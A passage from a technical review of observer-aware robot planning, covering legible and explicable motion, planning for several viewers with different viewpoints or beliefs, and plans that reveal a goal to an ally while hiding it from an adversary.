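where hₜ is the history up to step t. B can be any function, but Miura and Zilberstein mostly use Bayes' rule with a noisily rational agent, as in the map example. They take this rule from psychological research in which it matched people's judgments of an agent's goal well.

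Changing the reward R changes the kind of behaviour the agent produces. For legibility, R can increase as the observer becomes more certain of the agent's true type. For explicability, R can include a penalty equal to the probability the observer assigns to the agent being random. In a maze with two goals, the legible agent makes a detour away from the wrong goal, and adding the explicability penalty makes the detour smaller. The type can also be an ability. For example, if an observer doubts that a robot can handle an oddly shaped block, the robot picks the block up and puts it down again before starting work, to show that it can.

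An OAMDP resembles a partially observable MDP, the framework used by some of the systems for users of unknown expertise, in which the agent has a belief about a situation it can't fully see. In an OAMDP, the agent sees the whole situation, and the belief is the observer's.

### What the simplification assumes

A more general framework already existed. In an interactive POMDP, each agent keeps probabilities for the state of the world and for models of the other agents, who may be modelling it in turn. Miura and Zilberstein prove that this reduces to an OAMDP under five assumptions:

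1. The observer only watches and never acts.
2. The agent knows how the observer perceives and reasons.
3. The observer sees every state and action.
4. The agent sees every state.
5. The rewards have the form that B and R allow.

Their example of a self-driving car approaching a crosswalk does not fit the first assumption well, since pedestrians do react to cars. They defend the assumption by arguing that the car has to adapt to the pedestrian, not the reverse. To show that it has noticed the pedestrian, the car starts braking immediately and comes to a complete stop.

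These assumptions make planning easier, but it is still hard. With a Bayesian observer and a limited number of steps, deciding whether some policy reaches a given value is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE-complete problems are at least as hard as finding a shortest explanation, which is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. Interactive POMDPs are thought to be much harder to solve, with a running time that is doubly exponential in the size of the problem.

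The problem is hard because the observer remembers how the agent reached its current position, so the agent can't plan from that position alone. In their proof, Miura and Zilberstein translate a logical puzzle in which the agent sets some variables to true or false, the others are set at random, and the agent has to make a formula true whatever the random values are. Each variable has its own type, which the observer rules out if the variable is set to false. Her belief therefore records every choice, and the final reward depends on whether those choices satisfy the formula. The problem is still NP-hard even if nothing happens by chance and the agent must always take the same action in the same state.

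In the tests, exact search with AO*, the method used earlier for planning questions, exceeded the limit of 60 minutes or 2 gigabytes of memory on some of the maze and car problems. UCT, which samples possible futures at random and concentrates on the promising ones, improved on the agent's ordinary policy in every problem but one, where that policy was already the most explicable. The scores were calculated for an assumed observer, since no people took part.

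### Rounding off beliefs and adding messages

UCT gives no guarantee about how good its policy is after a fixed amount of time. *Approximation Algorithms for Observer Aware MDPs* (Miura, Buffet and Zilberstein, 2024) presents two algorithms with guarantees. Both replace the infinite range of possible beliefs with a regular grid. Grid-VI updates its estimates across the whole grid, while Grid-RTDP uses rough estimates to concentrate on promising states. Grid-RTDP performed about as well over time as the existing method, which has no guarantees.

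The grid grows quickly with the number of types. If the observer's probabilities go up in steps of 0.1, there are 11 possible beliefs about two goals, 1,001 about five and 92,378 about ten, and the agent needs estimates for each belief in every state. Rounding can also cause errors, because the value of a situation can jump between two nearly identical beliefs. For example, an observer who gives a goal a one-in-a-million probability becomes certain the agent has it after seeing an action that is impossible under every other goal, while an observer who gives it a probability of exactly zero will never believe the agent has it.

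Sometimes it is simpler for the agent to say where it is going. In *Observer-Aware Planning with Implicit and Explicit Communication*, Miura and Zilberstein (2024) let the agent send a message or stay silent with each action. Sending a message can incur a penalty. The observer treats messages as evidence. In the experiments, she assumes that at each step the agent sends a true message with probability 0.4, a false one with probability 0.1, and otherwise none. In a maze where each goal has a colour and a shape, two of the four possible messages are true of any goal and two are false, so a message quadruples the odds of a goal that fits it relative to one that doesn't. Model reconciliation, by contrast, assumes that the person accepts every update completely.

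An agent can combine movements and messages to reveal its goal. In one maze with five goals, the agent's first moves make two of them unlikely. It then sends "green", which makes one of the remaining three less likely, and "square", which leaves only the true goal likely. Sending "green" at the start would have been less useful, because one of the goals the moves later made unlikely is also green.

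Messages also help when actions fail. In a recycling task, an observer who sees a bottle land in the wrong bin can't tell whether the robot dropped it or doesn't know where bottles go. The robot can remove the doubt by announcing which bin it is aiming for.

This version is also PSPACE-complete. To save time, Miura and Zilberstein's search chooses the message and the movement separately, so it doesn't have to try an obviously bad message with every possible movement. In tests on 60 random mazes and 30 recycling problems, this helped most clearly with the recycling problems and rarely made results worse.

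### Observers who see only part of what happens

A supervisor rarely sees a robot's whole trip, and *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning under Partial Observability* (Lepers, Thomas and Buffet, 2025) drops the assumption that the observer sees everything the agent does. It adds a set of observations and a sensor model, which gives the probability of each observation after an action. The observer now has to estimate the agent's location as well as its goal. The agent still knows everything, including what the observer has seen, so it can track the observer's belief.

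They also replace the fixed type with a target variable that can change at each step. This variable can be the agent's next action or position, which makes predictability easier to handle because the agent's penalty at each step is the chance that the observer's best guess is wrong. Any OAMDP with the usual Bayesian observer can be rewritten in this form, and the problem remains PSPACE-complete.

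Lepers and colleagues tested the method in small mazes where the observer can see only some of the cells. They scored the results by total penalty, so lower numbers are better.

| Aim | Observer-aware policy | Ordinary best policy | Observer's noisy model of the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legibility, left goal | 3.59 | 4.12 | 6.76 |
| Legibility, middle goal | 3.10 | 3.56 | 7.59 |
| Legibility, unreliable sightings | 3.02 | 3.26 | 4.32 |
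| Explicability | 1.05 | 1.51 | 3.09 |
| Predictable actions | 1.61 | 3.41 | 6.30 |
| Predictable positions | 2.46 | 8.40 | 10.99 |

The main baseline is the noisy model, which occasionally makes a pointless move. The ordinary best policy is a stricter comparison, because a robot that ignored the observer would follow it. Compared with that policy, planning for the observer reduces the penalty by only 7 to 13% for legibility, but by 53% for predictable actions and 71% for predictable positions.

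Some of the robot's behaviour makes sense. When the observer has only a 50% chance of noticing the robot in a visible cell, the robot takes a longer route through more of the visible cells. It can also inform her by staying out of sight, because if she would expect to see it in a certain cell on its way to the middle goal, not seeing it there makes that goal less likely.

To make the left goal clear, the robot moves in and out of the same visible cell several times before going on. The assumed observer becomes surer of the goal each time, but a real supervisor might well think the robot was stuck. The legibility reward in this test doesn't include M⁰, which would represent that suspicion. In a test of predictable actions without a penalty for moving, the robot never reaches its goal. It settles in a hidden spot and keeps trying to move down. The observer correctly predicts this action but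 believes the robot is somewhere else. Adding a small penalty for each step solves the problem.

### When the agent doesn't know how the observer reasons

All these planners assume that the agent knows the observer's belief function, yet researchers disagree about what that function is. Chakraborti and colleagues point out that some systems assume an observer who calculates probabilities, while others assume one who accepts any goal for which a consistent plan exists. *A Unified Framework for Planning in Adversarial and Cooperative Environments* (2018) takes the second approach. Its observer keeps a set of possible states and discards those that don't fit what she has seen, without ranking the rest.

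An interactive POMDP can in principle represent an agent that is unsure which kind of observer is watching, but no published planner seems to extend the simpler OAMDP to do this. The rest of this section is therefore an unpublished derivation from Miura and Zilberstein's definitions.

Suppose there are K candidate observers with belief functions B₁ to B_K, and the agent gives candidate k probability wₖ. The agent can calculate every candidate's belief from the history, so it has to track its own state and K beliefs, and update them all after each action.

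The probabilities wₖ stay the same throughout, because the observer is passive and does nothing to show which candidate she is, and the agent's own actions are no evidence about her. It would be a mistake to add the candidates to the observer's list of hypotheses and apply Bayes' rule to both together, because the agent would then update wₖ based on its own actions.

If Vₖ(π) is the value of policy π when candidate k is watching, the agent can choose the policy with the highest expected value or the one with the best worst case:

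expected value: maximise w₁V₁(π) + … + w_K V_K(π)

worst case: maximise the smallest of V₁(π), …, V_K(π)

On the map, suppose the robot is going to the laboratory and its objective depends only on the probability the supervisor gives to that room after the first stretch. She may be a trusting observer, who never considers M⁰, or a suspicious one, who initially gives it a probability of 0.1. She may also be a third kind of observer, who considers all goals that are still reachable equally likely. This third observer would learn nothing about the goal from the first stretch, because the robot can reach both rooms from anywhere.

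| First stretch | Trusting | Suspicious | Accepts any reachable goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Laboratory side | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.50 |
| Yard | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.50 |

If the observer can only be trusting or suspicious, the yard has the best expected value when the robot is more than about 89% sure that she is trusting. Below that, the laboratory side does. The laboratory side has the best worst-case value, 0.77, whatever the probabilities are.

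Adding the third candidate exposes a weakness of the worst-case rule. The worst case is now 0.50 for the laboratory side and 0.48 for the middle. If the robot gives more weight to the extra minute than to a difference of 0.02, it takes the middle route and gives up a large improvement for two observers because of a third it can't influence. One remedy is to compare each route with the best the robot could do for the same observer. The laboratory side is never more than 0.09 below that best, while the middle can be 0.48 below it and the yard 0.76.

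On longer trips, the observer is the same person throughout, so the worst-case rule requires the agent to add up the rewards for each candidate over the whole trip before taking the lowest total. Taking the lowest reward at every step would be too pessimistic, because it would combine low rewards from different candidates.

Neither rule moves the problem into a harder complexity class if the candidates are Bayesian and the agent has a list of them. A search can go through the possible futures as before, keeping K beliefs and K running totals instead of one of each. In practice, the extra beliefs could still require much more computation. With two goals and steps of 0.1, a grid has 11 beliefs for one observer but up to 1,331 combinations for three, although many of these could never occur together. The two-model test that saved so much computation for conformant explanations has no obvious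 counterpart here, because no candidate is the hardest to convince on every route. The suspicious observer is harder to convince than the third one if the robot goes through the yard, but easier if it takes the laboratory side.

*Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, a book by Sreedharan and colleagues, describes a planner that keeps a separate belief for each of two observers who are both present but have different sensors. Some of its methods could also work for a single observer whose expectations are uncertain, because a weighted sum over real observers has the same form as an expected value over candidates. But only one of the candidates is real, whereas a robot watched by several people affects what all of them believe. If the robot could see how the supervisor reacts, or ask her where she thinks it is going, it could start to rule out the other candidates, though it would need a model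 that includes her reactions or answers.

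## Choosing actions for several cooperative observers

A robot watched by several people can drive only one route, and they may interpret it differently. The supervisor expects the robot in the corridor, while a colleague who knows about the rubble doesn't. A swerve to the left is obvious from a balcony but hard to notice from the side. A person with their back to the loading dock misses the first few minutes of the trip, however expressive the robot's motion is.

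Most of the research deals with position and visibility. But the problem of combining several people's reactions is easiest to see with expectations.

### Three routes and three observers

Suppose the rubble only narrows the corridor, and each of the three routes takes the robot twelve minutes, so it has no reason of its own to prefer one. The people watching think the routes take the following times, in minutes:

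| Route | Supervisor | Receptionist | Technician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 4 | 4 | 18 |
| Basement | 7 | 7 | 13 |
| Atrium | 10 | 12 | 10 |

The supervisor and the receptionist haven't heard about the rubble, and the receptionist can see that the atrium is crowded. The technician knows about the rubble but overestimates it, and thinks the lift is slow.

As before, a route's score is the extra time it takes in a person's model, so a lower score means a more explicable route. The weighted sum in the last column uses a weight of 6/8 for the technician's score and 1/8 for each of the other two.

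| Route | Supervisor | Receptionist | Technician | Average | Worst case | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 0 | 0 | 8 | **2.67** | 8 | 6 |
| Basement | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | **3** | 3 |
| Atrium | 6 | 8 | 0 | 4.67 | 8 | **1.75** |

The average favours the corridor, the worst case favours the basement, and the weighted sum favours the atrium.

The average counts a minute of surprise equally, whoever experiences it, so the robot can leave the technician completely baffled because the other two are satisfied. The worst-case rule minimizes the surprise of whoever is most surprised, regardless of how many people are on each side. If ten more receptionists arrived, all expecting the corridor, the robot would still choose the basement. The rule also gives a lot of influence to anyone with very odd beliefs.

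To use a weighted sum, somebody has to decide whose understanding matters most. There may be a good reason to favor one observer, for example that the technician holds the emergency stop. If the other two observers share the remaining weight equally, the corridor is selected when the technician's weight is below 0.375, the atrium when it is above 0.571, and the basement in between. But weights can't always produce a compromise. If everyone thought the basement took five minutes longer than the best route, instead of three, no set of weights would select it, although it would still have the best worst case.

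All three rules assume that the scores are comparable and that surprise grows steadily with the delay. If people instead ignored delays of up to two minutes and stopped the robot for anything longer, one person would stop it in the corridor and two would stop it in the atrium. All three would stop it in the basement, even though that route looks like a compromise.

### The same movement from different places

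In 2016, Nikolaidis, Dragan and Srinivasa showed in *Viewpoint-Based Legibility Optimization* how much a viewer's position matters. In their example, a robot arm reaching for the right-hand bottle swings out to the right to make its goal clear. This works for somebody across the table, but the swing is barely noticeable from the side.

The planner projects the arm's movement onto the flat image that the viewer sees and calculates legibility in that image. From the side, the more distant bottle appears higher, so the arm exaggerates its movement upwards. This makes the movement clearer from the side but less clear to an observer who knows the arm's exact position, so improving a movement for one viewer can make it worse for another.

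The planner also exaggerates the robot's motion only where the viewer can see it, because exaggeration is useless while the robot is out of sight. With two viewers, however, the stretch of the path hidden from one may be the only part visible to the other.

In online studies, people understood movements better when the planner had allowed for their viewpoint. With a simulated arm, based on 278 responses, they identified the goal 44% of the time, compared with 20% for movements that ignored the viewpoint. Both rates are below the 50% expected from guessing between two bottles, as in the main example. Nikolaidis and colleagues concede that moving the arm differently may not be enough from some angles, and suggest using the head and torso as well. Their planner optimises for one viewpoint at a time.

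### Averaging over everyone at the table

Faria, Melo and Paiva (2021), in *Understanding Robots*, extended this to groups. Faria (2023), in *Using Legibility to Improve Interactions with Agents during Multi-User Interactions*, a doctoral thesis, describes the work in more detail. For N viewers, the planner maximises

group legibility = (Leg₁ + Leg₂ + … + Leg_N) / N

where Legₙ is the legibility of the movement as viewer n sees it. The weights are equal because the robot doesn't know beforehand which viewpoints are most informative. Faria also argues that equal weights guarantee that the movement stays in everyone's view. None of the group movements in the simulations left anyone's view, but an average can't guarantee this, because a large gain for two viewers can outweigh losing the third.

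The simulations had three objects on a table and three viewers. In 25 of 36 comparisons, movements planned for the group had a higher average legibility than movements planned for one viewer. Faria attributes the other eleven results to viewers with an especially good view. That can't be the whole explanation, since the group planner was supposed to maximise that average. It must have missed better movements, probably because it improves a path in small steps and can stop before finding the best one.

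In a video study, 315 people watched a simulated arm reach for a soda can, a rubber duck or a telephone. The arm's movements were planned either for the group or for a single viewer.

| | Planned for the group | Planned for one viewer |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity rating | 7.34 | 6.46 |
| Confidence, out of 10 | 6.05 | 5.16 |
| Average time to identify the object | 10.2 seconds | 11.3 seconds |
| Correct within six seconds, among those who got it right | 79.6% | 68.5% |

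All four differences were statistically significant. The single-viewer figures pool movements planned for each of the three viewpoints, so the study doesn't show that averaging works better than tailoring a movement to the person watching. Pooling also hides whether people at any one viewpoint were worse off. The planner was designed for groups, but each participant answered an online questionnaire instead of sitting at the table with others.

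In an earlier study in the thesis, a Baxter robot poured water for 33 participants in groups of three, each holding a cup. It used direct movements, legible ones, or a hybrid that chose between them by simple rules, such as moving directly when the cups were close together. The legible movements came from human demonstrations and did not account for the three viewpoints.

Participants reacted significantly faster to the hybrid movements than to the legible or direct ones, which didn't differ significantly from each other in reaction time or number of wrong guesses. Legible movements tended to help people realise that the robot was about to serve them. This advantage almost disappeared when the robot was serving somebody else, so a movement that is clear to its target isn't necessarily clear to the rest of the group.

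### Diners who can't see the whole room

In *Observer-Aware Legibility for Social Navigation* (2022), Taylor, Mamantov and Admoni studied a robot waiter approaching one of two tables. Their score multiplies the probability a diner assigns to the correct table by how visible the robot is to that diner, and averages the result over the trip. Visibility is 1 at the centre of the diner's view and falls to 0 at the edges of a 120-degree field.

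They planned a separate robot path for each of five seats at one table, and a baseline path for an observer who sees everything. 300 people each watched 60 videos, covering every combination of path, seat and destination, and moved a slider to show which table they thought the robot was approaching. One measure was how long a participant had been continuously right by the time the robot arrived.

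The tailored paths helped people in seats with a poor view, but were less effective for people in seats with a good one. When the robot was going to the viewers' own table, the tailored paths also caused more confusion for people in three of the seats. In one of these seats, people became unsure again an average of 0.81 times per trip, up from 0.38. The researchers suspect that a sharp turn made people think the robot was going to pass them.

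People often did worse on a path made for someone in another seat when the robot was going to the other table, but the follow-up tests found no significant loss when it was coming to their own table.

The researchers' visibility figures suggest a reason. For trips to the diners' own table, the path made for the second seat was visible from every seat for at least as long as any other path they tested. For trips to the other table, which path was more visible depended on the seat. The diner in the worst seat could see 44% of the path made for that seat and 25% of the path made for the fourth seat, while the diner in the middle could see 61% and 70% of those paths, respectively.

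What people can see also matters, not just how close they sit to each other. Neighbours on one side of the targeted diner consistently did better than those on the other, although both were the same distance away, because they could see more of the area the robot came from. Taylor and colleagues didn't build a planner for the whole table, but they warn that adding up the scores may neglect people with poor views, while favouring the person with the most restricted view may make the path worse for everyone else. The average and the worst case have the same weaknesses in the example of the three routes.

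Amirian, Abrini and Chetouani (2024), in *Legibot*, also plan a robot's motion in restaurants. Their robot predicts the path it would normally take to each person nearby. It then chooses a path that resembles the one to its actual target and differs from the others, counting only the parts that the target person can see. The method therefore treats everyone else as possible destinations and does not model them as observers.

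In the study, 132 people watched videos of a simulated robot and judged whom it was approaching. The researchers scored the answers from 0 to 1, giving the most weight to the earliest part of the trip. The confidence interval for the score was 0.75 to 0.85 with the legible planner and 0.5 to 0.6 with the ordinary one. People did significantly better with the legible planner in the first and second quarters of the trip, but not in the third. The team also ran the planner on a real Pepper robot, but only as a demonstration.

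A follow-up with a real robot suggests that early clarity may not be the right aim. In *Goal-Expressive Movement for Social Navigation*, Taylor (2024) had 32 people watch a Fetch robot move between six goals. When the robot first had to cross an area where its goal was hard to convey, people were confident of the goal for longer if the robot made its expressive movements later in the trip. This was true with or without a distracting task. A planner for several people might therefore do better to look for a later stretch that they can all see than to compete for their attention at the start.

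*From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* (Yammanuru, Lusardi and colleagues, 2026) gives the most general formula. Each observer sees only part of the area, and the planner maximises a weighted sum of the legibility of what each observer sees. The designer chooses a weight from 0 to 1 for each cooperative observer. The experiments were simulations without human judges. None included two cooperative observers, so they don't show how weighting would resolve a conflict between them.

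Helping teammates understand a robot sooner doesn't always make the team faster. *Teammates, Am I Clear?* (Faria, Melo and Paiva, 2025) simulated teams in which a follower had to work out the leader's next target. When collecting food, teams with a legible leader took significantly fewer steps on five of seven grid sizes. When hunting moving prey, they took about 90 steps instead of 113 on the smallest grid, but there was no significant difference on the two larger ones, possibly because the leader's detours gave the prey time to regroup. Each team had only one follower, and no people took part.

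### Different beliefs are a different problem

The planners for several viewpoints assume that everyone knows the same map, considers the same goals and expects the robot to move efficiently. A better view won't help the supervisor if she doesn't know about the rubble. It may make things worse, because she will see more of a route she considers pointless.

Work on legible planning often excludes such cases explicitly. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (2026) assumes that every plan in the robot's model has exactly one valid description in the observer's model, so the two models never need reconciling.

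Explicable planning allows for mistaken beliefs, but usually only those of one person. *Explicablility as Minimizing Distance from Expected Behavior* (2016) balances a plan's cost against its distance from what a single human model predicts. *Designing Environments Conducive to Interpretable Robot Behavior* (2020) also takes one human model as given, and chooses the lowest-cost plan among those that score best under that model. The book by Sreedharan and colleagues describes a planner for two observers, but it aims to show a goal to one while hiding it from the other.

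In principle, the cost-based score is easy to extend to several people. The cost of the best plan in each person's model is fixed, so it doesn't affect which plan has the lowest weighted sum. An ordinary planner can therefore set each action's cost to the weighted sum of the costs that the people attribute to it. In the example, the combined times are 14.5 minutes for the corridor, 11.5 for the basement and 10.25 for the atrium, so the planner chooses the atrium, as before.

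The worst-case rule takes more computation because the planner has to keep a separate total for each person, as it would for several candidate observers. Under any of the rules, the designer has to decide how to score a plan that someone thinks is impossible, and that choice may determine the result.

Nobody seems to have tested such a planner with people. The viewpoint studies varied what participants could see, not what they believed about the task. A direct test could give people different floor plans, have them watch the same robot together, and record who tries to stop it. This would show whether a route that mildly surprises everyone is better than one that baffles a single person.

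## Revealing a goal to allies and hiding it from adversaries through different sensors

Until now, everyone watching the robot has been on its side. Suppose instead that its parcel is valuable and a thief is watching as well as the supervisor. The supervisor needs to know which room the robot is heading for, but the thief mustn't find out. Both are watching the same trip, so the robot can do this only if they perceive or know different things.

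### Hiding or showing a goal to one observer

*A Unified Framework for Planning in Adversarial and Cooperative Environments* deals with one observer at a time. She knows the robot's planning model and a list of n candidate goals, but not which one is the true goal. She sees the robot's actions only through a sensor model, which gives her one observation for each action and the state it leads to. Different actions can produce the same observation, so she keeps every state that fits what she has observed. A goal stays on her list if at least one of those states satisfies it.

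A plan is k-ambiguous if at least k candidate goals remain possible at the end, and j-legible if at most j remain. Both kinds of plan must reach the true goal. Only the observer's final belief counts, so a j-legible plan might reveal nothing until its last step, unlike the legible movements described earlier, which reveal the goal as soon as possible.

The order of two actions can determine whether a plan reveals or hides its goal. Suppose an observer knows that a port has a single crate in stock. Her informants report when the port loads a crate or takes in new cargo, but not which crate or what cargo. She knows what is on the ship if the port loads the crate before taking in the cargo, but not if it takes in the cargo first. The two plans have the same cost.

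A robot can also influence how much a person notices. An early version of *A Unified Framework for Planning in Adversarial and Cooperative Environments* demonstrates this with a Fetch robot that adds sugar to a cup. To hide the ingredient, the robot distracts a person by asking them to stir, then takes the sugar from an unlabelled container, so the person can't tell whether it was sugar or salt. To reveal the ingredient, the robot asks the person to pass the container labelled "sugar".

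In the published version's experiments, the observer learned only the type of each action, such as "load truck", and had five candidate goals. The table shows the average number of actions in a plan.

| Domain | Optimal plan | At least 3 goals remain | At most 2 goals remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 9.6 | 12.3 | 12.4 |
| Logistics | 23.7 | 28.6 | 27.3 |
| Driverlog | 11.2 | 14.3 | 13.5 |

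Hiding the goal made plans 21 to 28% longer. Finding a plan of either kind took 2.5 to 4 minutes on average, compared with a few seconds for an optimal plan. The averages exclude the 25 of 150 problems that reached the 20-minute limit.

### One trip and two beliefs

Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati (2019), in *Signaling Friends and Head-Faking Enemies Simultaneously*, put an ally and an adversary in the same problem, which they call the mixed-observer problem. Each observer i has a sensor model Oᵢ and a belief Bᵢ, which is a set of states. After the observation oᵢ at step t, the new belief is

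Bᵢ(t) = every state s′ that some action a can reach from a state in Bᵢ(t − 1), provided that Oᵢ(a, s′) = oᵢ(t)

The observer starts from every state that was possible before, considers every action, and keeps the resulting states that match the latest observation.

Suppose the robot is in the middle of an open hall with a room at each corner. It can reach any room by taking one step north or south and one step east or west. The supervisor's sensor distinguishes moves north or east from moves south or west, while the thief's distinguishes moves north or south from moves east or west. Both sensors come from one of Kulkarni and colleagues' test domains. The robot goes to the north-east room by moving north and then east.

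| | Where the supervisor thinks it could be | Where the thief thinks it could be |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | The middle | The middle |
| After moving north | One step north or one step east | One step north or one step south |
| After moving east | The north-east room, two steps north or two steps east | Any of the four rooms |

The supervisor knows the goal, because only one of her three positions is a room. The thief has ruled nothing out.

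Kulkarni and colleagues score such a plan by its goal difference:

goal difference = (goals the adversary still considers − goals the ally still considers) / (n − 1)

The largest possible gap is n − 1, so the best score is 1. The trip to the north-east room has a score of (4 − 1) / (4 − 1) = 1.

The north-west room is harder. The supervisor observes one move of each kind, which also fits the south-east room, so the score is only (4 − 2) / 3, or about 0.67. A detour wouldn't help, because her sensor counts how many moves went north or east and how many went south or west, and in an open hall those counts can never distinguish the two rooms.

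In the published example, a truck has to deliver two packages. Two factories, A and B, have two packages each, so there are six possible pairs. The ally's barcode database identifies the factory a package came from, but not the package itself. The adversary can't tell the packages apart. If the truck loads both packages from factory A, the ally knows which pair it is and the adversary still considers all six possible, so the score is (6 − 1) / (6 − 1) = 1. If it loads one package from each factory, four pairs remain possible for the ally, so the score is (6 − 4) / (6 − 1) = 0.4.

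Kulkarni and colleagues present these as two plans the truck could choose between, but a valid plan must deliver the two packages specified by the goal, which is what the observers are trying to find out. If the order is for one package from each factory, the truck can't improve its score by loading two from factory A. As with the rooms, the best possible score depends on the goal.

The same score can also describe different situations. With six goals, the score is 0.4 if the adversary considers all six possible and the ally four, but also if the adversary considers three possible and the ally only one. The ally is certain of the goal only in the second case. If the ally has to be certain, limiting the number of goals they may still consider is safer than maximising the score.

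### When both observers see and know the same

If the supervisor and the thief start with the same belief and have the same sensor, they receive the same observation after every action and apply the same rule to it. Their beliefs and lists of goals are therefore identical at every step, so every plan has a goal difference of 0.

In a footnote, Kulkarni and colleagues say there is nothing to balance if the sensor models are the same. That is slightly too strong, because their definition allows the observers to start with different beliefs. If both observers see the robot enter the left-hand door, but only the supervisor knows that this door leads to the laboratory and not the archive, then only she knows the goal, although they saw the same thing.

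For a score above 0, the robot needs some distinction that the ally can make and the adversary can't, so different sensors alone aren't enough. If the thief's sensor picks up everything the supervisor's does and more, and he knows at least as much at the start, then every state he considers possible is also possible for her. He can never have more goals on his list than she has, so the score can't rise above 0. If instead the supervisor's sensor picks up everything the thief's does, and she knows at least as much at the start, the score can't fall below 0.

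### Two ways to find a plan

The first solver is an integer program, which describes the problem using yes-or-no variables linked by constraints. The variables represent which action the robot takes at each step, which state it is in, what each observer perceives, which states are in each belief, and which goals are possible at the end. The constraints require the robot to reach its true goal and the beliefs to follow the update rule. Standard software then looks for the plan with the largest gap between the adversary's list of possible goals and the ally's.

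The result is the best plan within a fixed number of steps, though a longer plan might score higher. The program also needs variables for every state, and f facts can produce up to 2^f states, so it soon becomes too large to solve.

The published constraints contain an error. They require the program to count a goal whenever a state in the observer's final belief satisfies it, but they don't stop it from counting other goals. Since the program maximises the adversary's count, it could count every goal for the adversary, whatever the robot does. One more constraint would fix this. The reported scores come from counting the goals in the final beliefs directly, so the error can't have inflated them. But if the team's code had the same error, the plans may not have been the best ones.

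The second solver is a search with preset limits: at least k goals for the adversary and at most j for the ally. At each step, it stores the robot's actual state and both beliefs, and gives priority to the option with the lowest value of

distance from the robot's state to its true goal + distance from the adversary's belief to k − 1 decoy goals − distance from the ally's belief to the n − j goals it should exclude

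These distances are quick estimates of the remaining cost. The search stops at the first plan that reaches the true goal within both limits, even if another plan would score higher.

An ordinary planner can ignore a second route to a place it has already reached, but here the second route may leave the observers with different beliefs. The search starts by treating two situations as the same if the robot's state is the same. If it finds no plan that way, it also compares one other state from each belief, then two, and so on. It is guaranteed to find a plan eventually if one exists, but it could take extremely long. Even with one observer, deciding whether a suitable plan exists is EXPSPACE-complete, so the memory required can grow exponentially with the size of the problem.

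### What the guarantee assumes

If all the candidate goals are equally likely, Kulkarni and colleagues state that a plan within the limits k and j has three properties:

- The adversary can identify the true goal with a probability of at most 1/k.
- The ally can identify it with a probability of at least 1/j.
- The goal difference is at least (k − j) / (n − 1).

The robot must also know both sensor models and what each observer knows at the start. Sreedharan and colleagues restate the result in their book and add that the goals must be independent.

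The equal-likelihood condition matters in practice because a thief who knows that 70% of parcels go to the north-east room can guess correctly 70% of the time, even when all four rooms fit his observations.

Making the goals equally likely isn't enough to hide the real one either. Suppose the robot's software always moves north or south first when the goal is the north-east room, and east or west first for the other three. All four rooms still fit what the thief observes, so setting k = 4 should give him at most a one in four chance of guessing the goal. But if he has a copy of the software, he can run it for each room and identify the goal with certainty by finding which room produces the observations he received.

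The method for a single adversary includes a defence against this, which works as follows:

1. Pick k goals at random, including the true one.
2. Pick one of these k goals at random and treat it as the true goal.
3. Find a plan for that goal whose observations fit all k goals.
4. Discard the plan but keep its observations, and look for a plan that produces the same observations and reaches the real goal.

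An adversary who reruns the software may find out which goal it used in step 2, but the software chose that goal at random. In the tests, this version took 28 to 60% longer than producing the observations alone.

The mixed-observer search has no such step and plans directly for the true goal. Its guarantee therefore holds against an adversary who checks which goals fit the observations, but not against one who can also run the planner. Lepers and colleagues acknowledge a similar limitation in their probabilistic planners, which assume the observer doesn't know that the agent may be trying to trick her.

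Chakraborti and colleagues call a planner secure if it produces the same observations whichever goal it is given. With two observers, only the adversary's observations would have to stay the same. In the hall, the robot could always make its north or south move first. The thief would then receive the same two observations for every room, so knowing the rule wouldn't help him. The supervisor, however, could use the rule to identify all four rooms, including the two that her sensor alone couldn't separate. For example, if she observes "north or east" and then "south or west", she knows the robot went north and then west. This rule is not part of Kulkarni and colleagues' method, whose observers never reason about how the robot chooses its plans.

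### Results in six domains

Kulkarni and colleagues tested their solvers on 30 random problems from each of six domains. In the three small domains (moving around a grid, pushing a box, and collecting cans for recycling), each problem had three candidate goals. In all three, the integer program had the highest average goal difference and an ordinary planner that ignored the observers had the lowest. The search was in between, but it was faster than the integer program and found shorter plans.

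The other three domains were Blocksworld, Logistics and Driverlog, with five candidate goals per problem. The integer program couldn't run on these domains. The search used limits of k = 3 and j = 3, with a time limit of 20 minutes per problem.

| Domain | Average goal difference | Standard deviation | Problems that timed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0 of 30 |
| Logistics | 0.24 | 0.21 | 3 of 30 |
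| Driverlog | 0.36 | 0.26 | 4 of 30 |

With five goals, a score of 0.25 means that the adversary considers one more goal possible than the ally does. The gap is small partly because the limits allowed even a plan that left both observers with three possible goals.

The team also ran the two earlier single-observer methods on these problems. One hid the goal from the adversary without limiting how confused the ally could be, and the other informed the ally without hiding anything from the adversary. The mixed search had a higher average goal difference than either method in all three domains.

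Kulkarni and colleagues attribute this to the guaranteed minimum score, which is 0 when k and j are equal, and say that the other methods could fall below it. But that explanation doesn't fit the sensors they describe. The ally learned everything the adversary did, which was the type of each action, and also something about the objects involved, such as "stacked block a or b". If both started with the same information, no plan from any method could have scored below 0. A simpler explanation is that each of the other methods ignored one of the observers.

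The researchers designed these sensors to favour the ally, reasoning that a robot would probably give its allies tools for understanding it. This is reasonable, but the tests therefore don't show how large a gap a robot could achieve with sensors that people happen to have. Both observers were also calculations, with no forgotten observations or missed inferences.

### Leaks and wrong sensor models

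The method stops working if the adversary obtains the ally's observations. In the hall example, suppose the thief can also see the supervisor's display. If his sensor shows "north or south" and hers shows "north or east", he knows the robot went north. Together, the two sensors identify every move. When the robot goes to the north-west room, the thief therefore knows more than the supervisor, who still can't rule out the south-east room.

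An adversary with access to everything the ally observes and knows can rule out every goal that the ally can, so the goal difference can never be above 0. In the truck example, the adversary's list would shrink from six pairs to one. A robot that doubts its ally's security could raise j and tell the ally less, but it can't both inform the ally fully and protect itself against a leak.

The supervisor might give the goal away without sharing any data, for example by walking to the north-east room to meet the robot. Kulkarni and colleagues' observers only watch, so their planner doesn't account for this.

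The robot may also be wrong about what an observer's sensor can detect. If the thief can tell north from south, the trip to the north-east room leaves him with two possible rooms instead of four. That raises his chance of guessing correctly from one quarter to one half, but the robot would still calculate a perfect score.

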